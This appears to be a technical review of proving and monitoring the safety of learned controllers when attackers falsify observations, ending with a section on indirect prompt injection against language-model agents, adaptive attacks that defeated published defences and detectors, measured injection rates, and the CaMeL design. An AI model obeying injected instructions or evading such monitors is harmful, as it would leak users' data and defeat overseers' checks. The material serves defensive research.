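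R_{t+1} = {f(x, π(o)) : x is in R_t and o is admissible in state x}

If the policy uses earlier observations, x has to include them. The controller is safe up to step T if none of these sets contains a bad state.

To prove safety for an unlimited time, the engineer looks for an invariant set S that contains every starting state and no bad state. If the plant is in S, its next state must also be in S, whichever permitted observation the controller receives. The plant then can't leave S, however long the attack lasts.

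On the toy link, for example, an invariant set proves the earlier limit on the queue. If an attacker can understate the delay by at most 3 and the controller sends 12 − d packets, that limit is 5 packets, so let S be every queue of 5 packets or fewer. If the queue is 5, the lowest possible report is 2, so the controller sends 10 packets and the queue stays at 5. From a queue of 4, the lowest report is 1, and the controller sends 11, which again gives 5. In general, for a queue q of at least 3,

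next queue ≤ q + (12 − (q − 3)) − 10 = 5

For a queue below 3, the controller sends at most 12 packets, which adds at most 2 to the queue. So S is invariant, and a buffer that holds 20 never overflows. The proof takes a few lines and covers every permitted sequence of false reports, however long, which a check of ten or a million steps could not do.

### Certified training and repair

A Lyapunov function is a convenient way to describe an invariant set when the plant has several variables. It assigns each state x a number, V(x), that behaves rather like energy. If V can't rise above some level ρ from any state with V(x) ≤ ρ, those states form an invariant set.

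Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and a function of this type together. Their plant is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright, while a disturbance of up to 10% of the motor's maximum torque pushes on it. The key condition is

V(next state) ≤ ρ for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every permitted disturbance

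A second condition limits how strongly the disturbance can affect the pendulum's motion. During training, a gradient search looks for states that violate the conditions, and the algorithm adjusts the controller and V to remove these violations. A separate program then tries to prove that none remain.

The certified region covered 12.5 units of area (angle times angular speed), compared with 0.16 for an established method based on matrix inequalities. Most of this gain came from the verifier, which already certified 8.2 units for the initial controller. Training and verification together took 32 minutes. An attack found no violation in a region of 13.1 units, and the proof covers nearly all of that region for this small plant.

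When a controller fails verification, the engineer has to repair it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair such controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, using controllers that they train by gradient descent but can convert exactly into digital circuits. Each controller divides the plant's states into cells and takes the same action throughout each cell, which makes the reachable set much easier to calculate.

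Changing only the action just before a collision may not prevent it, because the car may already be going too fast to stop. ReachECO therefore works backwards from the failure until it finds a step where a different action still leads to safety. It then changes the actions only in the cells concerned and recalculates the reachable set. If the set stops growing before it includes a bad state, the controller is safe for an unlimited time.

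Kresse and colleagues tested this on cruise control, where a car must not hit a slower one ahead. They repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time from about 96% of the conditions in which braking could still prevent a crash. ReachECO took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the cells when it was given the states that made a crash unavoidable. When it was given only the rule that the cars must not touch, it took about 19 seconds and changed about 13%. The repairs also raised average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

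In another task, a controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original fault was real or came from an overestimate of the reachable set. This matters little for a worst-case argument, because the repaired controller is safe either way.

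Neither study includes an attacker who falsifies observations. The disturbance on the pendulum acts on the motor, and the cruise controller reads the true distance and speed. To cover false reports, the verifier would have to consider every action the policy might take under any admissible report, as in the proof for the toy link. If the attacker could report an empty road at any time, the car might accelerate towards the vehicle ahead, and no repair could make a controller safe if it relied on that reading alone.

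### Designing against every permitted network

An engineer can also start from a model of the network and search for a controller that handles every network behavior the model allows. *Syntra* (Pan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for live video. At each round trip, its controller chooses the sending rate, the video quality, whether to skip a frame, how much redundant data to add to protect against loss, and how to group frames for that protection.

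Their network model resembles the one in *"Solving" Congestion Control*, where an adversary may delay packets within a limit. The controller doesn't know the link's capacity or buffer size. Syntra keeps a belief set of every capacity, buffer size and queue length that could explain recent measurements, much like the belief set in Sun and Zheng's defence. In a simplified case with no delay or buffer, if the sender transmits 10 bytes and the receiver acknowledges all 10, the capacity must be at least 10 bytes per step.

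Syntra then searches ahead like a chess program, trying each action the controller could take, then the worst measurement the network could return, for six moves on each side. Each search examines between 10,000 and 100,000 positions and takes less than a minute, which is still far too slow for live video. Syntra therefore collects the recommended actions and trains a decision tree to imitate them. The tree takes less than a millisecond per decision.

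Pan and colleagues describe the result of Syntra, a worst-case design method, as robust even against an adversarial environment, but they do not prove this. Syntra's search uses a limited set of actions and stops after six moves. The final tree reproduces every action in its training data, but nobody has formally verified it yet.

A dishonest receiver can violate the network model's limits. If the measurements contradict one another, Syntra drops the oldest ones until the rest are consistent. This is reasonable when a link's capacity has changed, but with a dishonest receiver it could make the controller discard accurate measurements and keep false ones.

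### Are real closed loops too complex to model?

Zhang and colleagues' objection that most plants are too complex to analyse is still largely true. Kresse and colleagues note that no algorithm can calculate reachable sets exactly for general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and they tested only systems with few variables. The proofs for the pendulum covered four variables, two for the pendulum and two for the controller's memory. He and colleagues kept their network's hidden layers to 26 neurons so that they could calculate the bounds, and still needed about 2.5 seconds per position. According to Marzari and colleagues, there are no standard benchmarks for proofs over many steps, and the estimates become looser with more steps.

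But a safety proof needs limits on what the plant can do, and these can be much simpler than an exact model. In a second experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues assumed only that the motor's torque was within 25% of the commanded value. They still certified a region of 8.1 units in just under two hours, and the proof covers every motor within those limits. The network model in *Syntra* similarly covers many real complications with a single limit on delay.

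In Pan and colleagues' tests, a controller designed with a loose model outperformed established ones even on a simple link with fixed capacity, and it cut 95th-percentile packet delay by a factor of more than six. These tests do not prove the controller safe, but they weaken the claim that planning for the worst case makes a controller so cautious that it must waste most of the link.

The objection therefore applies more to detailed properties of large controllers than to a simple limit on a plant that an engineer can describe in a few inequalities. None of these studies proves a plant-level property for a trained congestion controller that receives false acknowledgements. Proving that the buffer never overflows looks feasible for a single link of known capacity, where a hard cap on the sending rate would be enough. It looks much harder for a shared link of unknown capacity, because the sender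 must then rely mainly on the attacker's reports to judge how much it can safely send.

Approximate methods scale better, but they don't always suit this threat model. Marzari and colleagues compare ways to map every input that makes a small collision-avoidance network choose an unsafe action. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the unsafe region. That tradeoff works very well for an engineer who wants to know where to retrain the network, but an attacker needs only one input from the 9.5% that the method missed.

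Memory can similarly help a controller withstand an attack while making its safety harder to prove. A controller that remembers its past actions can resist false reports better, as the two-state link showed, but its decisions then depend on its internal state as well as its latest input. The verifier therefore has to work out which internal states an attacker could produce, and Marzari and colleagues explain that current methods often include states that no real history could create.

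Designers can make choices before training that simplify verification. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend ReLUs or similar neurons and advise against inputs that duplicate one another, such as Pensieve's separate records of download time and throughput. A small network with a few well-chosen inputs may perform slightly worse than a large one in ordinary tests, but a solver is much more likely to be able to check it against every input an attacker could write.

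## Can a monitor keep an unproved controller safe when measurements are corrupted?

When a learned controller is too large for a solver to check, an engineer can use runtime assurance to limit the harm it can do. A monitor tracks the plant while the learned controller runs, and switches control to a simpler, verified controller (the fallback) when danger is near. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents this as a practical complement to verification, particularly where complete verification is infeasible. The design depends on accurate measurements of the plant's state, but an attacker who can falsify the controller's measurements can often falsify the monitor's too.

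### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unproved controller was a student pilot. The pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

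That system did not need a theory of how pilots fly. Similarly, an engineer using runtime assurance has to verify only the monitor and the fallback, and can retrain the learned controller without repeating the proof.

The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared.

- The safe set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall.
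- The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can still keep the car safe. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so at this speed the car must be at least 25 metres from the wall.
- The trigger set contains every state in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. It has to be smaller than the recoverable set, because the car keeps moving between checks.

If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car may travel 2 metres before the next check and then need almost 26 metres to stop. Handing over at 30 metres therefore leaves enough room, but waiting until 10 metres is too late, even though the car is still in the safe set. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common way to choose the trigger set is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest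 the state could move in one time step.

### The monitor's own measurements

Hobbs and colleagues define the monitor's decision as a function of the plant's state, but a real monitor has only measurements. If an attacker adds 60 metres to the reported distance, the monitor keeps the learned controller running until the car hits the wall. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the usual guarantee requires both the monitor's decision software and the fallback to run correctly. In this example the car crashes even though both run correctly, because the reported distance is wrong.

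The monitor and the controller often share sensors. ReGuard's rules, for example, use the same observations as Sage. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore requires the safety case to include an analysis of any shared sensors.

Engineers can allow for a monitor that makes random mistakes. If it misses a dangerous state 1% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is one in a million. Al-Eryani notes that the strongest earlier guarantee for an imperfect monitor uses measured error rates in this way to bound the risk. But an attacker who can cause one miss can probably cause the next two as well. The measured error rate then doesn't limit the risk, just as a clean test record doesn't.

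### How many false channels can a monitor tolerate?

A monitor with several sensors can compare them. Secure state estimation is the study of when such comparisons reveal the true state despite an attack. Its standard model is a linear plant:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t

o_t = Cx_t + e_t

The matrices A, B and C are known, and e_t is what the attacker adds to the readings. The attacker can write any values, but only on q channels, and it can't switch channels later. A plant is observable through a set of channels if their readings over time, together with the known actions, determine its state. For example, two readings from a position sensor also give the speed, but a speed sensor alone never gives the position.

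Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that the plant's state can be recovered when up to q sensor channels are attacked if and only if the plant stays observable after any 2q of them are removed.

It may seem odd that the number is 2q when the attacker has only q. Suppose the state is a single number that never changes, two sensors measure it directly, and one of them may be false. The sensors report 0 and 4. There are two explanations:

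- The state is 0 and the second sensor is false.
- The state is 4 and the first sensor is false.

True states of 0 and 4 both fit the readings with one false sensor, so no calculation can determine which is correct. If a third sensor reports 4, the true state must be 4, because 0 would require two false sensors and q = 1 allows only one. The monitor therefore needs three sensors when q = 1, so that one remains after any two are removed.

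The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the difference between two states shows up on only 2q channels. The attacker falsifies half of those channels to hide the difference. The other half still shows it, but an attacker who controlled that half instead could have produced the same readings.

Fawzi and colleagues relate this result to error-correcting codes, which recover a message if few enough of its symbols are wrong. A system can never correct errors in half or more of its sensors. For almost all choices of A and C, it can correct errors in any number below half, or up to three out of eight, but regular, symmetrical systems can do much worse.

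### False data in power grids

In the two-sensor example, the monitor can at least detect that something is wrong. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) notes that detection is guaranteed only if the plant stays observable after any q channels are removed. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to make all the readings consistent with a false state.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to do this to a standard alarm. A control centre models its meter readings as m = Mx plus small errors, where x is the state of the grid and M depends on the grid's layout. It calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then raises an alarm if the leftover mismatch, m − Mx̂, is too large. Suppose the attacker adds Mc to the readings, for any vector c. The estimate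 moves by exactly c, and the mismatch becomes

(m + Mc) − M(x̂ + c) = m − Mx̂

The quantity the alarm checks hasn't changed, so the alarm stays silent however large c is. The attacker who reported 45 and 25 amperes instead of 30 and 10 on the three linked electricity meters used a small version of this attack.

On a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to falsify only 10 to put a chosen error into one state variable. A real attack would be harder because the attacker would have to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and faults, and tamper with meters that are often in guarded substations. The attack also assumes a simplified linear model of power flow, and experienced operators might notice something odd.

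### An overload that the monitor can't confirm

Al-Eryani applies these ideas to the monitor in runtime assurance. The plant is a simulated ring of six radio cells. The state gives each cell's load relative to its target, scaled so that the safe limit is 1 in either direction. Load that leaves one cell moves to its neighbours. Six of the eight channels, one per cell, are derived from phones' reports. The other two are trusted counters that base stations calculate themselves.

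The central theorem concerns a monitor that hands control to the fallback only once the state has left the trigger set. Such a monitor keeps the plant safe, whatever the learned controller does and whatever the attacker writes on q channels, if and only if the plant stays observable after any 2q channels are removed. The restriction is important because a monitor that always kept the fallback in charge would need no measurements.

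The theorem assumes noiseless measurements and a monitor that reacts without delay. The "only if" half also requires that the learned controller can push the plant into the hidden state. On the six-cell ring, three or more actuators were enough to do this, but one or two were not. With too few actuators, this attack is unavailable even though the measurements are ambiguous.

The ring tolerates one corrupt channel but not two. To see why, suppose the cells are numbered 0 to 5 and the trusted counters are in opposite cells, 0 and 3. The attacker has compromised the learned controller, which moves load out of cells 4 and 5 and into cells 1 and 2. The attacker also writes the phone-derived reports for cells 1 and 2.

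| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True load | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Phone-derived report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Trusted counter | 0 | None | None | 0 | None | None |

The counters show no anomaly, because the extra load reaching cell 0 from one side cancels the shortfall from the other, and the same happens at cell 3. The monitor's data fit two explanations, each requiring two corrupt channels. Either the network is fine and the reports from cells 4 and 5 are false, or cells 1 and 2 are overloaded and their reports are false.

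In Al-Eryani's simulation of this kind of attack, a monitor that accepted whichever explanation suited the attacker never handed over control in 30 steps. The true state left the safe set at step 16, when the monitor's estimate was 65 times too small, and later reached 52.9. Load can grow without limit in this linear model, so that value means little for a real cell. The important result is the missed handover, which more computing power would not have prevented.

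### When only part of the state matters

A monitor doesn't always need the whole state. If an operator cares only about the total load on the ring, the pattern in the table is harmless, because the extra load in cells 1 and 2 equals the shortfall in cells 4 and 5.

Al-Eryani's second theorem uses this fact. Let Hx be the quantities that the safety property refers to, such as the total load or the load in one important cell. The monitor then needs only that, whichever 2q channels are removed, any two states that the remaining channels cannot distinguish have the same Hx. On the ring, the monitor can tolerate two corrupt channels instead of one if the property concerns a single cell, and three if it concerns the total load. It can still tolerate only one if the property covers three cells.

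Tan and colleagues had already proved a related sufficient condition for linear plants. Their example is a vehicle with two position sensors and two speed sensors for each direction of travel, one of which may be false. If the two position sensors disagree, the vehicle can't determine which is correct, so it can't guarantee staying inside a fence. It can still guarantee a speed limit, because the other sensors determine its speed.

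In a wider test of 32 networks, Al-Eryani found that a property about total load raised the tolerable number of corrupted channels in 78% of them, with a median gain of four. It gave no benefit in networks laid out as one-way chains. The gain is useful only if total load is what the operator needs to limit, since a network can be within its total limit while one cell is badly overloaded.

### Acting on the worst consistent state

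When the readings are consistent with several states, a monitor can act on the worst of them. Al-Eryani's set-valued monitor computes every state consistent with the readings and hands over control if any of them lies outside the trigger set. As long as the true state is among those computed, the monitor will hand over whenever the true state is outside the trigger set.

Al-Eryani ran five monitors against the same attack:

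| Monitor | Largest deviation (limit 1) | Hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that suits the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Hands over when the explanations disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Set-valued | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Set-valued, but uses out-of-date states | 18.5 | Step 18 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.770 | Step 14 |

The set-valued monitor kept the plant safe and left the learned controller in charge eight steps longer than the monitor that handed over at any disagreement. The set-valued monitor has to project its estimates forward to the current step, because it first recovers the state at the start of a window of readings. Without this projection, it acted two steps after the plant had left the safe set.

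The least-squares monitor, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, fits one state to all the readings without accounting for possible attacks. It also kept the plant safe here, because the false reports lowered its estimate but didn't completely hide the overload. This is weak evidence in its favour, since the attack was designed to defeat a different monitor, and an attacker who knew that this one used least squares would choose different values.

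The set-valued monitor keeps the system safe but reduces availability, the share of time the learned controller can run. In the two-sensor example, suppose the limit is 3 and the true state is 0. A single false reading of 4 forces a handover, and the attacker can keep the fallback running for as long as it likes. Extra sensors would remove the ambiguity about the true state, but an attacker who has compromised the learned controller could still choose when to trigger a handover by pushing the true state to the edge of the trigger set, where handing over is correct.

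For a mobile network, that may mean a period of poor load balancing. This is better than an undetected overload, but it may still give an attacker who only wants to degrade the service what they want.

The fallback may need reliable measurements too. Al-Eryani's proof assumes that the fallback can bring the plant back from any recoverable state. A sender that falls back to a fixed low rate can do this without reports, but a fallback that moves load between cells needs accurate reports of which cells are overloaded.

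A monitor can deal with this problem by choosing an action that is safe for every state that fits the readings. In a simulation by Tan and colleagues, an attacker controlled three of the vehicle's eight sensors, and four different states fitted the readings. At each step, their filter changed the planned command as little as possible while ensuring that, for all four states, the vehicle would use up no more than 5% of its remaining distance from any limit. The true vehicle and the false one both stayed within bounds.

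Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested a similar method on a real drone inside a virtual fence. Their proof assumes that the filter can always find a suitable command. They say this is hard to verify in general, and under some attacks no such command exists. When the filter found none, the drone received a command to stop moving, which is a sensible fallback for a drone that can hover but not for an aeroplane, which can't stop in mid-air.

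### How much noise is too much?

Real measurements contain noise, which makes more states consistent with the readings. Al-Eryani's third theorem shows how much noise the set-valued monitor can accept before it starts to hand over unnecessarily. It uses four numbers:

- v is the largest possible size of the noise over the monitor's window of readings (the square root of the summed squares).
- τ is the level of the safety output at which the monitor hands over.
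- τ0 is a lower level, up to which the operator wants the learned controller to keep running.
- γ is a margin of observability, unrelated to the discount factor. It is the smallest change in the remaining readings when the safety output changes by 1, after the removal of whichever 2q channels make that change smallest.

If two states fit the same readings, noise has to account for the difference between them on the channels that neither explanation treats as corrupt. That difference is at most 2v, so the safety outputs of the two states differ by at most 2v/γ. When the true output is τ0 or less, the worst consistent output is therefore at most τ0 + 2v/γ. The monitor stays quiet as long as this doesn't exceed τ, which gives the condition

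γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ0)

In Al-Eryani's example, γ = 0.913, τ = 0.30 and τ0 = 0.20. With v = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, so the condition holds easily. With v = 0.1, it is 2.0, so the condition fails. The condition starts to fail at a noise level of about 0.046.

The plant stays safe even if the condition fails, because the worst consistent state is still at least as bad as the true one. The monitor still hands over in time, but it may also hand over when the plant is well inside its limits. Safety does require the noise to stay below v. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the true state will occasionally fall outside the set that the monitor checks, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

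The margin is also more reliable than a yes-or-no test of observability. Al-Eryani estimated the ring's equations from 400 samples of its behaviour, with an error of about 0.14%. With these estimated equations, the yes-or-no test indicated that the ring could tolerate three corrupt channels, when it could tolerate only one. The small estimation errors had broken the ring's symmetry, which made the hidden patterns visible in principle but far too faint for a real monitor to use. When Al-Eryani ignored margins below 0.001, the estimated model gave the right answer.

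### Where to put trusted channels

The theorems so far allow the attacker to corrupt any q channels. But an attacker who controls only phones can't forge readings from the trusted counters, so the operator can often rule out attacks on those counters in advance.

| Trusted counters on the ring | Tolerable number if any channel may be corrupt | Tolerable number if only phone-derived channels may be corrupt |
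|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, ruling out attacks on the counters raises the number of corrupt channels the monitor can tolerate from two to six, which is every phone-derived channel. Three counters determine the state on their own, so the monitor can ignore the phones. With only two counters, the monitor still needs the phones' reports to determine the state, and ruling out attacks on the counters makes no difference.

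The position of the counters can matter as much as their number. Al-Eryani found that when any channel might be corrupt, the ring can tolerate two corrupt channels if two counters are in neighbouring cells, but only one if they are as far apart as possible. Spreading sensors out usually gives better coverage, but on this ring the hidden pattern cancels out in opposite cells, and no such pattern cancels out in two neighbouring cells at once. The opposite could be true on another network, so an operator has to calculate the best positions for each one.

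An attacker can influence some measurements without fully controlling them, such as an average that a base station calculates honestly from phones' reports. Al-Eryani handles these by limiting how far an attacker can move each reading. The example network tolerated a shift of up to about 0.13 in every phone-derived channel at once. The base station's software would have to enforce that limit.

On the toy link, the sender's own records are a trusted channel. The sender can calculate the queue from the number of packets it has sent and the link's capacity of 10 packets per step, without using the receiver's reports. Whatever the receiver reported, a monitor with those records could switch to a fallback that sends 6 packets per step in time to keep the buffer from overflowing.

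If the receiver is dishonest and the shared link's capacity is unknown, almost any readings would be consistent with an overloaded link, so a set-valued monitor would probably use the fallback controller most of the time. Runtime assurance therefore looks more promising for mobile networks than for congestion control, because a mobile operator owns some of the measuring equipment.

### Limits of these guarantees

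Al-Eryani's results come from simulations and use a linear model of a network whose real behaviour is nonlinear. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for nonlinear plants and tests them on a simulated vehicle, but its method still requires an exact model of how the plant moves.

The attacker also needs an accurate model to avoid detection. In Al-Eryani's simulations, the attacker left detectable traces in 92% of trials when its model was wrong by 1%, and in 76% when it was wrong by 0.5%. A designer can't rely on such errors in a worst-case argument.

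The theorems also assume that the set of corrupted channels stays fixed. Fawzi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is usually slow compared with the estimation, and that an attacker has no reason to give up a sensor it already controls. This argument is reasonable for meters in a substation but less convincing for an attacker with many hijacked phones, who can use different ones at different moments. Al-Eryani notes that an attacker who rotates between channels can defeat systems that withstand attacks on a fixed set.

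Computing time is another obstacle. The simplest method checks every combination of sensors that might be under attack. With eight sensors and three attacked, there are 56 combinations; with 50 sensors and ten attacked, there are about 10 billion. Al-Eryani's estimator works this way and is too slow for a control loop that runs every 10 milliseconds. The method in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) avoids listing every possible state, but its commands are more cautious. Calculating in advance how many corrupt channels a network can tolerate is more practical, and took Al-Eryani about three minutes for a network of 500 cells.

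Even with perfect measurements, a monitor can keep the system safe only if its fallback is strong enough. Al-Eryani tested this with a truthful attacker, whose phones create real load. The system stayed safe when the attacker added two sessions per period to one cell, but not when it added five, because the fallback couldn't remove load as fast as the attacker added it. The monitor detected the problem and handed over correctly, so a better monitor would not help. A stronger fallback or a cap on how much load a few phones can create would help.

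## Does the threat model carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent fits the definition of a learned controller because it is a trained model that repeatedly chooses an action based on what has happened so far and observes the result. For example, a user might ask an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a named program with certain arguments, such as an email program with a recipient and a message. Its observations are the results the tools return, and strangers may have written much of their content.

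| | Congestion controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | A network link | The user's files, accounts and computer |
| Observation | Figures calculated from acknowledgements | Web pages, emails, files and other tool outputs |
| Action | A change in the sending rate | A tool call |
| Who can write observations | The receiver and machines on the path | Anyone who can email the user or edit a page the agent reads |
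| Trusted channel | The sender's own clock and packet counts | The user's request |
| Example of a safety property | The buffer never overflows | Private files never reach an outsider |

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines prompt injection as a class of attacks in which crafted input makes a language model follow unintended instructions. In a direct injection, the user supplies the instructions. In an indirect injection, an attacker plants them in material the agent reads while working for someone else. Only indirect injection corresponds to an attacker who writes a controller's observations.

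### Text is harder to bound than numbers

A planted instruction can give a language-model agent a new goal, because the model reads the user's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of text. A false acknowledgement can mislead a congestion controller about the link, but it can't change the controller's goal. Someone attacking an agent can write what they want done, without working out how the controlled system will respond to a false reading.

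Email protocols hardly restrict what an attacker can write. A mail server checks a message's format but not its meaning. An attacker using only the 95 printable ASCII characters can write about 10^1978 different 1,000-character messages, compared with the 1,048 entries a dishonest vehicle can choose from in the I-SIG traffic system.

Worst-case proofs are harder for language-model agents, and not only because there are more possible inputs. A short proof covered every possible delay report on the toy link because delays have an order and the controller's response to a range of them is easy to calculate. Nobody has a comparable description of all the texts that a model would treat as an instruction to forward a file. Limiting the attacker to a perturbation ball doesn't help either, since a stranger's email has no clean original that it must resemble.

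Safe actions are also harder to define. Sending 12 packets means the same thing whoever asked for it, but emailing a payroll file to an accountant may be what the user wanted, or it may be theft. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at the same coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what the screen shows there.

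### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Developers have mostly tested agents by trying attacks on them, because they lack a usable description of the admissible set. Many tests used a fixed list of known injections, which repeats the mistake that made early image defences look stronger than they were.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

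Two of the defences change only the prompt, either by marking off text according to its source or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96% of the time. The search also beat four separate detectors that screen the text, three of them over 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

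Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. The search beat it 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret gave limited protection, as it did with the phantom cars at the Cologne junction.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. For images, automated attacks that need little computation usually find more errors than people do. Text has no equally dependable automatic test, so even a good score against an adaptive search may overstate robustness.

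### Injection rates in 2026

Newer models resist injection much better, and developers now publish measured rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the Claude Opus 5 card, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update to OpenAI's card for the three GPT-5.6 models.

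| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
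| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Each attempt counted separately | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same | Each attempt counted separately | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same | Each attempt counted separately | 2.94% |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the developers, but they show how much the setting and the number of attempts matter. If every attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. It took 200, which suggests that some scenarios are far harder to attack than others. But an attacker who can send 200 emails gets 200 attempts, so a worst-case argument shouldn't rely on the single-attempt rate.

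Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the calculation used for clean test runs, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% on new scenarios of the same kind. It doesn't limit the failure rate against an attacker who thinks of a different kind of scenario. Peters-Gill and colleagues urge similar caution about their own test, in which GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 fixed injections with no added defence. They note that participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

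Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies equally well to injection tests.

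### CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that limits what a model can cause even when injected text fools it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a meeting time.

1. A planning model, which sees the request and descriptions of the tools but no tool outputs, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
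2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the channel's messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Values calculated from it inherit those labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

If a stranger posts an instruction to delete the user's files, the planner never reads it, and the program contains no step that deletes anything. The stranger might still trick the second model into returning the wrong address. A policy can stop this by blocking messages to any address taken from an untrusted source, but it will also block the correct address, so Bob won't hear about the meeting.

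The labels work because the interpreter writes them. An attacker controls a message's content but not the record of its source, so that record is a trusted channel, like a counter that a base station keeps without relying on phones.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. If P is the program that the planner wrote from trusted information, and o_1, ..., o_T are the tool outputs, then

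*for every o_1, ..., o_T, the agent makes only a sequence of tool calls that P permits*

This resembles the toy controller that could send only 6 or 9 packets. An engineer can establish the limit without analysing a neural network, because the surrounding code enforces it. A second guarantee, that every call also satisfies the written policies, is only as strong as those policies.

### What the restriction costs

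Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a coordinating agent divided each task among four specialised agents. Giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the program was finalised before any data arrived. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent cannot respond to a result by adding a step that the planner did not foresee.

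Those runs enforced no policies, and policies also block some harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on 97 harmless tasks without an attacker, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL and their extension of it both blocked the same 17 tasks.

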